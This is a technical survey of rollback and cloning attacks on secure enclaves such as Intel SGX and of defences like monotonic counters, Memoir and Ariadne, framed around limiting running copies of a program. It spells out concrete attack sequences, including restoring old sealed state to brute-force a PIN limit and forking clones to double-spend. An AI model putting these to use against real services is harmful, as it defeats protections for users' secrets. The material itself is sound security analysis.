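# Fork and rollback attacks on secure enclaves, and the problem of counting running copies

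## What an enclave proves, and what a limit on copies would need

A secure enclave is a program, or a whole virtual machine, that the processor isolates from all other software on the same computer, including the operating system. Much of the literature calls this a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Enclaves are for people who have to run sensitive software on a computer they do not control, most often a cloud company's. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) lists key vaults, data analytics, machine learning, auctions and contact discovery for messaging apps among the existing and proposed uses.

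The host is the operator of that computer together with its operating system. It starts and stops the enclave, passes it every input and keeps its files, but the enclave's users do not trust it. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the best-known enclave technology, is built on this assumption. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) describes the aim of SGX as integrity and privacy for computation on a machine where all the privileged software may be malicious, including the kernel and the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines).

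In the threat model of *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023), such a host can launch virtual machines and containers at will, and delay or kill them. It can copy anything on the disk and later replace newer data with the old copy. It can also drop, delay or replay network packets. It cannot decrypt messages without the key, and the model assumes that it cannot break the processor's isolation either.

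Against this host, an enclave offers strong evidence of which program is running. By itself, it offers no evidence that the program has loaded its latest saved state, or that no other copy is running alongside it.

### Measurement and attestation

SGX keeps enclaves in a reserved region of memory. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the operating system loads the enclave's code there, while the processor tracks which memory page belongs to which enclave and aborts any access from outside.

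Because the untrusted operating system loads the enclave, users need proof that it loaded the right program. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes Intel's method. During loading, the processor logs each page's contents, its position relative to the other pages and its security flags. When loading ends, the processor fixes a 256-bit hash of that log, called the enclave's measurement, in a register named MRENCLAVE. Changing one byte of the code or moving one page changes the measurement. A second register, MRSIGNER, holds a hash of the public key of the enclave's signer, normally the developer, so all enclaves signed with the same key have the same MRSIGNER value.

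Attestation lets someone on another machine verify an enclave's measurement. In the procedure that Anati and colleagues describe, a service provider sends a challenge containing a random number. The enclave generates a new key pair and requests a report from the processor. The report contains both of the enclave's identities and a hash of its reply, which includes the public key. A special enclave on the same machine, the quoting enclave, checks that the report came from this processor and signs it with a key tied to the hardware. The provider verifies the signature, the measurement and the random number, and can then encrypt secrets to the enclave's public key.

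On 2 April 2025, Intel shut down the attestation service that relied on the 2013 signature scheme. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists one remaining method, which uses standard elliptic-curve signatures, but the logic of the procedure is the same. Intel has also dropped SGX from its newer desktop chips and keeps it on server processors.

The random number rules out a replayed attestation, because one from last week would contain the wrong number. It doesn't show how old the data is that the enclave then loads. An instance is one running enclave, from its start to its end. A hundred instances started from the same file have the same MRENCLAVE, so the measurement doesn't distinguish them. The fresh key pair lets a provider stay with the same instance while a session lasts. If the session breaks and the host offers a new one, the provider sees the right measurement and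 an unfamiliar key, as it would after an honest restart.

### Sealing

An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it must save any state it needs after a restart to the host's disk. It protects this state by sealing it, which means encrypting it and adding an authentication code, using a key obtained from the processor. The host then cannot read the file or alter it undetected.

Intel (2016) explains where the key comes from. Each processor leaves the factory with its own set of secret keys in its fuses, and Intel does not know one of them. The processor derives the sealing key from that secret and from one of the enclave's two identities, along with some version and owner settings. In outline:

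sealing key = f(processor secret, MRENCLAVE or MRSIGNER, settings)

The developer chooses which identity the file is sealed to. With MRENCLAVE, only identical code on the same processor can open the file, so a new version of the software can't read the old version's data. With MRSIGNER, other enclaves from the same developer can open it too, which makes upgrades easy. The simpler of the two sealing functions in Intel's developer kit uses MRSIGNER by default.

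That formula has no term for the instance. Anati and colleagues write that sealing to MRENCLAVE produces a key "available to any instance of this exact enclave". The key has to work across instances because a program restarted after a power cut is a new instance and must open the data that the old one sealed. But a second instance that the host starts while the first is still running can get the same key.

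### Enclaves the size of a virtual machine

AMD and Intel also sell processors that isolate whole virtual machines. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, dates to the company's third generation of EPYC server chips in 2021, according to Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview*. Under Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the hypervisor still creates, schedules and deletes virtual machines but cannot access their contents, according to Intel's white paper. Intel adds that TDX does not aim to protect a virtual machine against denial of service by the hypervisor. The host can also switch off an SGX enclave at any time, so attestation can support an upper limit on what runs but cannot guarantee that anything runs.

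SEV-SNP gives each launched virtual machine its own temporary identifier, REPORT_ID, according to IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft standard for describing attestations. Someone with attestation reports from two virtual machines can therefore tell them apart, but cannot use the identifier to detect a third whose report the host never forwards.

### Old state and extra copies

Sealing does not guarantee that state is fresh, meaning that it is the latest the enclave saved. In a rollback attack, the host stops the enclave, restarts it and supplies an older file, such as one kept from last week. The old file is genuine, so its authentication code is still valid.

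Angel and colleagues illustrate the harm with Signal, a messaging service whose users can back up secret keys under a short PIN. The backup service runs in enclaves in a public cloud. It saves a count of wrong guesses in a file and refuses further attempts at a set limit. A dishonest cloud operator could make a few guesses, crash the service, restore the file with the old count, and repeat this until it found the PIN.

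A cloning attack needs no old file. The host runs two or more instances of the same enclave at once and divides the inputs between them. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2023), in *No Forking Way*, distinguish two ways of making the clone:

- Live cloning copies a running program together with its working memory. SGX blocks this by design, because the processor assigns each encrypted memory page to one enclave and a copy of the page will not work in another.
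- Non-live cloning copies only the code and the saved state. In practice the host just starts the same program again with the same file.

Non-live cloning fails across machines if the clone needs sealed state, because a different processor derives a different key. SGX does not prevent it on a single machine. The host can start as many instances as the hardware has room for, and all of them derive the same sealing key. If a provider attests one instance and sends it a secret, and that instance seals the secret to disk, every clone can unseal it.

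Virtual machines are harder to keep in one place because cloud operators want to move them between computers while they run, which requires copying live memory. Intel's 2025 specification for moving TDX virtual machines handles this with a commitment step that bars the original from running and allows the copy to run. The specification doesn't cover snapshots, which are images that an operator stores indefinitely and later starts on a computer not chosen in advance.

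Rollback and cloning can both give one enclave two diverging histories, and an attack that does so by either route is a forking attack. Briongos and colleagues model the enclave as a machine that moves from state to state: in state S, on input I, it goes to the new state F(S, I). With an honest host, an enclave that starts in S0 and receives three inputs passes through

S1 = F(S0, I1), S2 = F(S1, I2), S3 = F(S2, I3).

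A dishonest host starts two instances from S0. It feeds I1 and I2 to one, which ends in S2, and I3 to the other, which ends in S3′ = F(S0, I3), a state in which I1 and I2 never happened. Suppose S0 is a balance of 100 coins, I1 and I3 are payments of 60 coins each, and I2 is a query that doesn't change the balance. A single instance that processed all three inputs in order would refuse I3 for lack of funds, but the two forked instances make both payments.

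If an enclave is protected against rollback, the host can fork it only by running clones that overlap in time, which the protection can miss. A second instance that starts after the first has saved S2 loads S2 and continues from there, so no fork arises. Without rollback protection, the host can run one instance, stop it, and start the next from S0, which a check for simultaneous copies would miss.

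### Four conditions for a cap

Most work on these attacks tries to keep a record consistent, so that there is only one balance, one count of guesses, or one version of a database. A cap is a limit N on how many instances of one program may run at the same time. Enforcing it requires restricting which instances can run, as well as keeping the record consistent.

A limit on running copies would have several uses. A software company may sell a licence for ten simultaneous copies and want to prevent an eleventh from starting. A limit on password guesses also depends on a limit on copies. If each copy allows ten wrong guesses, a host that starts a thousand copies from the same saved count gets 10,000 guesses, enough to try every four-digit PIN. A more speculative use is for digital minds, meaning minds that run as software. Whoever held the file of such a mind could copy it at will, and a limit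 might protect the mind itself or other people.

For a cap of N to hold, four things have to be true.

1. Each instance gains admission once. Suppose a register hands out N permits, and the program seals its permit to disk. A clone on the same processor can open the file and present the same permit, so N permits end up covering any number of instances. The permit has to attach to something that clones do not share, such as a key that the instance generates when it starts and never saves.

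2. No instance runs without admission. A register that counts only the instances that report to it places no limit on the others. The host decides what starts, so the refusal has to come from inside the enclave, in code that the measurement covers. A host that strips out the check gets a different MRENCLAVE, and with it an enclave that fails attestation and cannot open state sealed to the original measurement.

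3. A restart continues from the latest state. Otherwise the host could keep to N instances at every moment and still produce any number of diverging histories, one after another. The register needs fresh state as well, because an old copy of it would show free places that other instances have since taken.

4. A retired instance stays retired. Nobody can prove that the host has deleted a file, and any later instance of the same enclave on the same processor can derive the key to it. SGX does have a setting that looks like an answer. Anati and colleagues describe a value called OwnerEpoch, which enters into every sealing key, so that changing it makes all earlier sealed files on the machine unreadable. But the machine's owner controls the value and can set it back, and the old files then open again. Intel meant it for owners who lend or sell their computers, and it gives no protection against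 the owner.

LLD, the system Fernandez and colleagues built, comes close to these conditions for N = 1. An instance may run only while it holds a lease, a permission that expires within seconds unless the instance renews it. Code inside the enclave checks the lease with a separate service once a second, and also before any system call that could let the enclave's state out. An instance that has lost its lease to another terminates itself, but it can still compute between checks. This does no harm in the database server on which Fernandez and colleagues tested LLD, because no client ever receives the result, but it would violate a limit on the number of running copies.

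## Why an enclave cannot tell that its state was replayed or copied

Sealing lacks a property called state continuity. *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (Jangid, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual definition: a protected program that resumes after a reboot or crash must resume from the state it was in before. SGX does not guarantee this, and according to *Chimera* (2026), neither do the newer processors that isolate whole virtual machines. Better programming inside the enclave cannot solve the problem, because an enclave gets the same inputs after a replay as after an honest restart.

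### What an enclave has when it starts

*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) models an enclave formally. The enclave has a small protected memory and loses its contents when it stops. It can draw random numbers and obtain its sealing key. For permanent storage it has only store and load operations, and the host carries out both.

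Jangid and colleagues note that code inside an SGX enclave cannot access files or the network directly and must go through the host's operating system. In their attacker model, the host can call an enclave's functions in any order and with any arguments, pause the enclave at a chosen instruction, and return any value when the enclave requests a service.

Once an instance is running, it moves from state to state in the way already described:

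S(j) = F(S(j−1), I(j))

Here S(j) is the state after the j-th input, I(j) is that input, and F is the program. The first state of a new instance needs a rule of its own, because there is no earlier state in memory:

first state = G(k, r, D)

G is the start-up part of the program, k is the sealing key, r is the random numbers that the instance draws, and D is the file that the host supplies. G and k are the same at every start, while r is new each time and independent of earlier runs. Only D can contain information about the enclave's past, and the host chooses D.

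### Two histories with the same inputs

Take an enclave that has sealed its state S1 in a file c1, and compare two histories.

- **Honest restart.** The power fails just after the enclave has saved c1. The host starts a new instance and supplies c1.
- **Replay.** The enclave saves c1, processes another input, reaches S2 and saves c2. The host then stops it, starts a new instance and supplies c1.

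In both histories the new instance computes G(k, r, c1) with the same k and c1 and an r drawn in the same way. Suppose the programmer adds a test to accept honest restarts and reject replays. The test can use only k, r and c1, so it rejects honest restarts and replays with the same probability. If it accepts every honest restart, it also accepts every replay.

The file c2 exists only in the second history, but it is stored on the host's disk. If the enclave requests anything newer than c1, a dishonest host replies that there is nothing. An honest host would truthfully give the same reply after the power cut.

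None of this relies on a flaw in the cipher or the processor's isolation. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *ROTE*, trace the problem to the fact that the processor holds no persistent state from one run of an enclave to the next. (It does keep its factory keys, but those never change, so they carry no trace of what an enclave has done.)

The same reasoning applies to copies. In a third history, the instance that saved c1 is still running when the host starts another one from c1. The new instance again computes G(k, r, c1). The older instance cannot tell that the new one exists unless it can detect a physical trace, such as competition for the processor's cache. Briongos and colleagues report that Intel acknowledges it has no mechanism to distinguish enclaves that run the same code on the same machine.

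### Why the usual protections fail on their own

An old state file replayed to an enclave is still genuine, so it passes decryption and the authentication check. Wilde, Gruel and colleagues write in *The Forking Way* (2024) that an enclave fetching its state from disk has "no means to distinguish" the latest version from a stale one.

An enclave cannot reliably detect a rollback by keeping a hash of the newest file and comparing it at the next start. Brandenburger and colleagues reject this approach because a hash in the enclave's memory disappears when the enclave stops. A hash on the disk survives, but the host can restore the old hash together with the old file. With many files, a tree of hashes over all of them forces the host to restore the whole set at once, which it can do if it has copied the entire disk.

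Signatures have the same weakness, even when a separate device makes them. *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* (Swami, 2017) describes a key-management enclave designed for a cloud company. The enclave encrypted each new key for storage, using a number that must never repeat. It took this number from a security chip, which counted upwards and signed each value. But a host could start two copies of the enclave and give both the same signed value. The signature would be valid, so each copy would accept it and encrypt a different key with the same number. Reusing a number can completely destroy the security of this encryption mode, although Swami adds that it might do no harm here, because the encrypted data were themselves random keys.

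Random numbers work well against replay when two parties exchange messages. One sends a fresh number and the other must include it in a signed reply, so an old reply fails the check. This doesn't work for a stored file, because the enclave sealed the file before the new number existed and the disk has no key to sign a reply. Sealing a random number inside the file doesn't help either, because the number comes back with the file and the new instance has nothing to compare it with.

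Attestation lets an outsider check an enclave, but it does not help the enclave check its state file. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) points out that an SGX attestation shows an enclave as it was at initialization, so whatever the enclave loads afterwards leaves the attestation unchanged. The paper describes an attack that uses this gap to load a bad configuration. In its example, a customer wants to run a Python program in the cloud. The attacker starts the genuine Python interpreter in a genuine enclave, but configures it to load a malicious library. The measurement is still correct because it covers the interpreter and not the library. The library then goes through attestation in place of the customer's program and receives the customer's secrets. An attacker can use the same gap to load an old account balance without changing the enclave's code.

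An enclave cannot use a timestamp inside the sealed file to determine whether the file is the latest one. Suppose the enclave seals its state at 10:00 and restarts at 10:05. The file is five minutes old whether or not the enclave saved a newer one at 10:03 that the host is now withholding. The enclave also ordinarily gets the time from the host, which can misreport it.

With a clock that the host cannot set, the enclave could refuse files older than a certain age. If the limit is five minutes, the host can still restore the 10:00 file repeatedly until 10:05, while an honest machine that is down for six minutes loses its state. In *SGX enclaves*, a thread on Intel's developer forum, Sam5 asked how SGX code could defend against rollback. An Intel representative replied that the processor gives no direct protection, but that trusted time could limit how long a secret stays valid and a monotonic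 counter (a stored number that software can raise but never lower) could prevent replay.

### A new identity at every start

An enclave generates a new key pair for attestation each time it starts, so two clones will have different keys, except with negligible probability.

The clones have different keys, but they can't use this to detect each other because the host controls whether either one receives the other's key. Sealing the public key into the file doesn't help either, because a new instance also finds a key different from its own there after every honest restart.

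A client who recorded one key yesterday and receives another today knows that this is a different instance, but not whether yesterday's is still running. In the cloning attacks that Briongos and colleagues describe, the host connects two clients to different clones. Both attestations succeed, and neither client can tell whether they share an instance. They could find out by comparing keys, if they can communicate and each trusts the other's answer.

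Wilde and colleagues examined 29 designs that combine enclaves with a blockchain, a shared ledger on which many computers agree. Some of these designs use short-lived identities to tell clones apart. Wilde and colleagues conclude that this can protect enclaves that keep no state between runs, but it complicates bookkeeping whenever a machine joins or leaves. For enclaves that do keep state, they find no remedy that suits every design. Gregor and colleagues also use fresh identities, giving each "singleton" enclave its own, which an outside verifier checks. All these schemes keep the record outside the enclave.

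### A bank balance and a PIN

Matetic and colleagues illustrate a rollback with a bank account whose balance an enclave enforces. The host saves a copy of the sealed file when the balance is 300, then restores that copy after two payments.

| Event | Balance in the enclave | Total paid out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 300 | 0 |
| Payment of 100 to user 1 | 200 | 100 |
| Payment of 200 to user 2 | 0 | 300 |
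| Restart with the first file | 300 | 300 |
| Payment of 100 to user 3 | 200 | 400 |

The account has paid out 400 although it only ever held 300, and the enclave would still approve another 200. In the notation above, the last payment is

F(300, pay 100) = 200,

which is the same calculation as the first payment. The program contains no bug, and its check for sufficient funds works every time. The three users have nothing to complain about either, since each received the right amount. To notice the fraud, someone would have to add up all the payments or remember that the balance had already reached zero.

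Angel and colleagues describe an attack on Signal's backup service in which the state is a count of wrong PIN guesses. If, for example, the PIN has four digits and the limit is ten guesses, the host can try every PIN in at most 1,000 rounds of ten guesses by restoring the file in which the count is 0 between rounds.

A programmer might have the enclave save the new count before it answers each guess. This protects against an ordinary crash, because the enclave can't reveal a result without first recording the attempt. It doesn't protect against rollback, because the host can let the enclave write the new file and then supply the old one at the next start.

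A bank that discovers the overdraft might recover the money, but once the host has found the PIN, restoring the correct guess count does not make the PIN secret again. The attack works because each restore erases ten guesses from the enclave's state, while the host keeps a record that those ten were wrong.

Angel and colleagues point out that a rollback could also undo the revocation of a certificate or a change in who can access a file. If the enclave is a whole virtual machine, the host could restore an older version of the operating system with a known security hole.

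### Two instances from one state

In a cloning attack, the host can supply the latest file every time and still make the clones' histories diverge. In the earlier example of the 100 coins, two clones start from S0 and then receive different payments. S0 is the newest state when both start, so even a perfect freshness check at start-up would pass both.

The host can also split the traffic by type. Matetic and colleagues mention an attack in which the host sends all updates to one instance and all reads to the other. A client who writes a new value and then reads it back gets the old value, because the enclave that answers never received the update.

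Briongos and colleagues point out that instances running strictly one after another cause no fork, provided that each loads the latest state. Each instance then begins where its predecessor left off, so a chain of any length can produce one consistent history.

"Strictly" means that one instance must end before the next loads the file. If the first is still running and receives another input after sealing that file, the history splits there. This can happen even if only one instance uses the processor at any moment. Brandenburger and colleagues note that a host limited to one running enclave could still switch back and forth between copies. A paused instance keeps its state in memory and resumes from that state, whatever other instances have done in the meantime.

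Some enclaves have no changing state, so there is nothing to roll back. Cloning can still harm them if their output depends on chance, because, as Wilde and colleagues explain, the host can run many copies and use the result it likes best. If one copy gets a favourable result with probability q, then at least one of n independent copies gets it with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1 per cent, a hundred copies raise the chance to about 63 per cent. Wilde and colleagues found a practical case in Ten, a blockchain platform that picks which enclave may propose the next batch of transactions. An operator could start extra enclaves to improve its chance of selection, despite Ten's protection against rollback. The operator gains from having more copies than the designers expected, without making any record inconsistent. A cap on copies would address this kind of harm.

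### What a remedy has to add

A replay succeeds because k, r and D can be the same as in an honest restart. To detect the replay, the enclave needs another input that changes when the state changes and that the host can't roll back. Matetic and colleagues name two basic ways to provide this input: non-volatile memory that holds the state, or a separate trusted server that holds information for checking the state.

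An enclave with protected memory could number its saved states and record the latest number in that memory. If the memory contains 2 and the host supplies file 1, the enclave can refuse to continue. The two histories now differ, because after a genuine power cut at S1 the memory would contain 1.

The enclave can ask another party, such as a server, a group of machines, or its own clients, which version of its state is the latest. The host carries the messages, so it could replay an old reply. To prevent this, the enclave includes a new random number in its question, and the other party signs that number together with the version number. The host can still block the exchange, in which case a safely written enclave doesn't start.

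An outside record of the latest version number does not by itself rule out clones, because the number will match for any two instances that start from the newest file. Partly for this reason, *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for enclaves the size of a virtual machine, treats outside counters alone as insufficient. It also requires the trusted party to verify which instance may receive the storage keys and resume the saved state.

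Keeping a freshness record with a trusted party slows the system down. Virtual-machine enclaves have no local hardware for checking freshness, according to *CVM-Store*, so each update to the record requires sending the trusted party a message and waiting for the reply. If the system reports every write separately, the host can roll back at most one. Reporting writes in batches saves time but lets the host roll back any writes made since the last report.

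The other party must be safe from the same attack. If it is an enclave on an untrusted host, a restart wipes its memory too, and the file it loads afterward may be an old one.

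## Monotonic counters on one machine, and Intel's withdrawal of its own

A monotonic counter on the same machine can let a restarted enclave check whether its saved state is the latest, as long as the host cannot set the counter back. However, power can fail between raising the counter and saving the state, and the small protected memories that hold such counters are slow and wear out.

### Raising the counter and saving the file

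Suppose the counter stands at n, and the disk holds a file in which the enclave has sealed its state S together with the number n. When an input I arrives, the enclave

1. computes the new state F(S, I),
2. raises the counter to n + 1,
3. seals the new state together with the number n + 1 and passes the file to the host's disk,
4. releases its reply.

After a restart, the enclave opens the file it receives, reads the counter, and continues only if the counter equals the number in the file. In the earlier bank balance example, the file with a balance of 300 would carry the number 1. After two payments the counter is at 3, so the enclave refuses that file.

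The disk and the counter are separate devices, so the enclave cannot update both at the same instant. If the power fails between steps 2 and 3, the counter stands at n + 1 but the newest file carries n, and the enclave rejects every file the host can offer. Parno, Lorch and colleagues point out in *Memoir*, a 2011 design, that the program can then never advance again. A dishonest host gains little from this, since it could always switch the machine off, but an honest host can lose all of the enclave's data if the power fails at the wrong moment.

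Swapping steps 2 and 3, so that storing comes first, removes that danger. A crash between the two steps then leaves a file numbered n + 1 and a counter at n. The previous file still matches the counter, so if the host has kept it, the enclave resumes from there and processes the input again. This causes no inconsistency because nobody has seen a reply yet.

But the host can exploit this order. Take the enclave that limits PIN guesses, with its count of wrong guesses at 0 and the counter at n:

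1. The host sends a harmless request that also makes the enclave save its state. The enclave writes file A, with count 0 and number n + 1. The host kills the enclave before it raises the counter.
2. The host restarts the enclave from the old file and sends a PIN guess. The enclave writes file B, with count 1 and number n + 1, raises the counter to n + 1, and replies that the guess is wrong.
3. The host kills the enclave again and restarts it from file A. The number matches, and the count is back at 0.

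The host needs two restarts and one increment for each round. If an increment takes a quarter of a second, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes about 42 minutes, plus the time for the restarts.

| | Raise, then store | Store, then raise |
|---|---|---|
| After a crash between the steps | Counter n + 1, newest file n | Counter n, newest file n + 1 |
| Honest host | No file matches, and the state is lost | The previous file matches, and work resumes |
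| Dishonest host | Can disable the enclave for good | Can prepare two files with the same number and choose between them |

Parno and colleagues also reject fixing the first order by letting the host resubmit its last input after a crash, because the host can claim or cause a crash and then submit a different input. The counter cannot reveal the change, because it records only how many inputs the enclave has processed.

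### Memoir

Memoir closes this gap by storing a summary of the requests in place of their number. Parno and colleagues designed it before SGX existed, for isolated programs that they call protected modules. It needs a few bytes of protected non-volatile memory, meaning memory that keeps its contents without power. There the module keeps a value H, which starts at 0 and changes with every request r:

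H(n) = Hash(H(n−1) ‖ r(n))

The sign ‖ joins the two values end to end. Each H depends on every request so far and on their order, and nobody can feasibly find a different sequence that gives the same value.

For each update, the host first writes the current state file and the new request to disk. The module checks that the value in the file equals the protected H. It then computes the new H, stores it in the protected memory, and only then processes the request. If the machine crashes before the new state reaches the disk, the host supplies the previous file and the last request. The module hashes the two together, and if the result equals the protected H, this request was the last one and the module can safely run it again.

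That second run reveals nothing new only if the module is deterministic, meaning that the same state and request always produce the same reply. Memoir therefore draws its random numbers from a generator whose seed is part of the saved state. After guessing 1234, the host can crash the machine and repeat that guess as often as it likes, but it will get the same answer each time. It can't try 1235 from the old state, because the hash would not match.

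The protected memory has to change before the module processes the request. Parno and colleagues give the example of a password check that takes longer than some time t only when the password is wrong. If the memory changed after the check, a host that had no answer by time t would know the guess was wrong, and could cut the power before the module recorded it. They also considered a two-step commitment, in which the module returns an encrypted result and reveals it only once the host has saved it. But the host can use the size of the encrypted state, or the time taken to produce it, to decide whether to go through with the request.

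The hardware available at the time was a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip on the computer's main board. Parno and colleagues measured 10 to 15 milliseconds for a read of its protected memory and 34 to 82 milliseconds for a write. The memory was expected to survive only about 100,000 writes, so one write a second would exhaust it in less than 28 hours. The chip also had monotonic counters, but its specification required them to sustain only one increment every five seconds.

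A second version, Memoir-Opt, keeps most of the history in a register of the chip that can be updated without writing to permanent memory. Software can hash new values into this register, but only a reboot can reset it to zero. Just before a shutdown, a small protected routine condenses the register's contents into the permanent memory. This takes two permanent writes per boot, and Parno and colleagues estimate that the memory would then last over 136 years, which corresponds to about one boot a day.

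The host could try to cut the power before that routine runs, so that the register resets with nothing saved. Memoir-Opt therefore sets a guard bit in permanent memory while the register is in use, and treats a zero register with the guard bit set as tampering. The host could also try to rebuild an old register value by feeding in old requests, but this fails because each extension includes a secret that only the module can access. Because a sudden power failure looks like an attack, Memoir-Opt needs a battery-backed power supply that gives warning before the machine goes down. It also needs changes to low-level firmware, and Parno and colleagues suggest working with a firmware vendor to make them.

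The protection added 76 milliseconds to each request in their tests, and avoiding the permanent writes saved 17 of those. Their machine-checked safety proof has 5,816 steps.

Memoir can also retire an old version of a module. During an upgrade, the old version passes its encrypted state to the new version and enters a terminal state in which it refuses all further requests. The host cannot restore a file from before the handover, so the old version stays retired. On a single machine, this meets the fourth condition for a cap, provided that the protected memory survives and no clone of the old version is still running.

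Determinism is harder to achieve in today's enclaves than in the small modules of 2011. Memoir did not support multithreaded programs, whose order of execution varies from run to run. Many enclaves also draw fresh keys from the processor's random number generator, so a repeat run would give a different reply.

### Ariadne and the one-bit limit

Strackx and Piessens designed *Ariadne* (2016) to minimize wear on the protected non-volatile memory. It changes a single bit of that memory per update. This is the theoretical minimum, because if no bit changed, a replay of the older file would look exactly like an honest restart.

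Ordinary binary counting changes more bits than that. Going from 7 to 8 turns 0111 into 1000, which changes all four, and over a long count the average is close to two. A Gray code arranges the values so that neighbours always differ in one bit, for example

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.

In this simple version, half of the changes are to the last bit, so its memory cell would wear out first. Ariadne uses a balanced Gray code, which spreads the changes about evenly over the cells.

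To recover from crashes, Ariadne writes the state and the pending input to disk before it changes the counter. Changing the counter commits the program to that input. If the power fails before the change, the older file is still valid. If it fails afterwards, the new file contains everything the program needs to continue. To exclude attacks like the one with files A and B, Strackx and Piessens explicitly require that once a program has accepted an input, it must continue with that input or never advance again.

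The one-bit limit reduces wear but not necessarily delay, because a chip may take as long to write one bit as a hundred. The saving in wear also depends on the type of memory, since flash can typically clear single bits but can set them again only by erasing a whole block.

### How the SGX counters worked

SGX itself has no counter. Intel added one through a separate set of services. *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* (Cen and Zhang, 2017) describes these services for the sixth and seventh generations of Intel's Core processors. The intended uses included films and games that could be played only a limited number of times.

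The design relied on the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), a small computer with its own firmware, usually in the chipset and outside the main processor. The CSME has a battery-backed clock and a small store that Intel describes as replay-protected. Intel's Platform Services Enclave ran on the main processor and connected ordinary enclaves to the CSME. It had to obtain a certificate from an Intel server and then pair with the CSME once. The pairing gave them shared secret keys, with which they could set up a protected channel at every start. An ordinary enclave and the Platform Services Enclave first proved to each other that they ran on the same machine, then communicated over another protected channel.

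The counters themselves were entries in a database on the host's disk, arranged as the leaves of a hash tree. Each node above the leaves held a hash of its two children, so the single hash at the root depended on every counter on the machine. Only this root hash went into the CSME's store. To raise a counter, the Platform Services Enclave

1. read the counter's entry and the neighbouring hashes from disk,
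2. recomputed the hashes up to the root and compared the result with the hash in the CSME,
3. raised the counter and recomputed the path to the root,
4. wrote the changed entries to disk and sent the new root hash to the CSME.

If a host restored an old copy of the database, the comparison in step 2 would fail. This design let many enclaves share a very small store, but every update of any counter required a write to the same protected memory. Dividing the work among several counters would therefore not reduce the number of writes. Ariadne's saving is also unavailable, because a new hash differs from the old one in about half its bits.

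Each counter had a unique identifier and a rule about which enclaves could use it. The rule could specify the signing key, the measurement or both, and any clone of an enclave satisfied the same rule as the original.

All existing counters could also be lost, because the Platform Services Enclave started a new database if the pairing broke or the old database became corrupted. Cen and Zhang leave it to the programmer to detect and handle such a loss. If the enclave creates a new counter and continues with the old file, the host can delete the counters and then roll the enclave back, but an enclave that refuses to continue loses its data whenever the counters disappear by accident.

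A refusal doesn't cover the first start, when an enclave has neither a file nor a counter. The host can always present a restart as a first start by withholding the file. This is harmless for the PIN service, which would start without the secret that the PIN protects, but a register that hands out N places would start with all N free again. Somebody outside the machine has to initialize such a register once and recognize it afterwards.

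### The 2017 measurements

Matetic and colleagues tested Intel's counters and reported these results:

- An increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the computer model.
- A read took 60 to 140 milliseconds.
- After about 1.05 million writes, the memory was worn out and the counters were unusable.
- Reinstalling Intel's platform software, or removing the battery on the main board, deleted all counters.
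- After a reinstallation the software had to contact an Intel server, and without a connection there was no counter service.

The wear follows from dividing the allowance by the rate of use:

1,050,000 × 0.25 s = 262,500 s ≈ 3 days

| One increment every | The memory lasts about |
|---|---:|
| 80 milliseconds | 23 hours |
| 250 milliseconds | 3 days |
| second | 12 days |
| minute | 2 years |
| hour | 120 years |

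The figure of 1.05 million may not hold for every memory chip, but even a chip that allowed ten times as many writes would wear out in about a month at four increments a second. *Speicher* (2019) presents a storage system for enclaves that also needed a trusted counter, and it describes Intel's as extremely slow and too quick to wear out.

A PIN service with a million users who each enter their PIN once a month needs one counter increment every 2.6 seconds on average. Intel's counters could easily handle that rate, but their memory would wear out in about 32 days.

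An enclave can reduce wear and delay by processing many requests, raising the counter once, and only then releasing all the replies. This adds no opportunity for rollback, because the counter covers every reply before anyone sees it. If each increment takes 250 milliseconds, a user might wait up to half a second, since the previous increment may have to finish before the next can start. That delay is acceptable for a password check but often too long for a busy database with many dependent steps.

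Matetic and colleagues also raised a security concern about the counters' protected storage, which was in a flash chip shared with the BIOS (the computer's start-up firmware) and connected to the rest of the machine over a simple bus. The chip is passive and has no logic to reject an old value, so its protection against someone who can attach equipment to the bus depends on what the CSME can detect. Cen and Zhang write that the CSME voids the old counters when it detects that replay protection has failed, but they don't list the conditions it detects.

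### Intel withdraws the counters

Intel's support page *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, last reviewed in August 2021, dates the removal of the counters from Linux to version 2.9 of the software development kit. In a thread on Intel's forum, the user Jangid__Mohit_Kumar dated it to version 2.8 instead.

The release notes support the earlier date and show that the service had stopped working even before then. SGX on Linux came in two packages, the platform software that ran on each user's machine and the development kit for programmers.

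- Platform software 1.8 added the service on Linux.
- Platform software 2.7.100 removed the components that ran it. As Intel (2020) records, calls to the service from then on returned an error code meaning "unavailable".
- Development kit 2.8, dated 10 January 2020, removed the files that programmers needed to call it, according to Intel (2020) in the kit's own release notes.

So nothing was left to remove by version 2.9. The notes for platform software 2.8, from 16 January 2020, add to the confusion because their system requirements still list the management engine's software for users who want the service.

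Linux users could have trouble even when their platform software included the service, because it also needed another Intel component, the iCLS client. When the user Yi asked on the forum why a sample program found no counters, an Intel moderator replied that Intel was not distributing the iCLS client for Linux "due to multiple factors", which the moderator did not name.

Intel did give a reason for the withdrawal itself, in the thread that Jangid__Mohit_Kumar opened. An Intel customer support employee wrote that servers were the largest market for SGX, that few if any servers contain a CSME, and that Intel had therefore decided to remove the service from all platforms. When Jangid__Mohit_Kumar asked whether this was a market decision and not a response to security problems, the employee confirmed that it was. A support employee's forum post is weaker evidence than a published engineering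 decision would be, but it fits the release notes, which already excluded Intel's Xeon E3 servers from the service.

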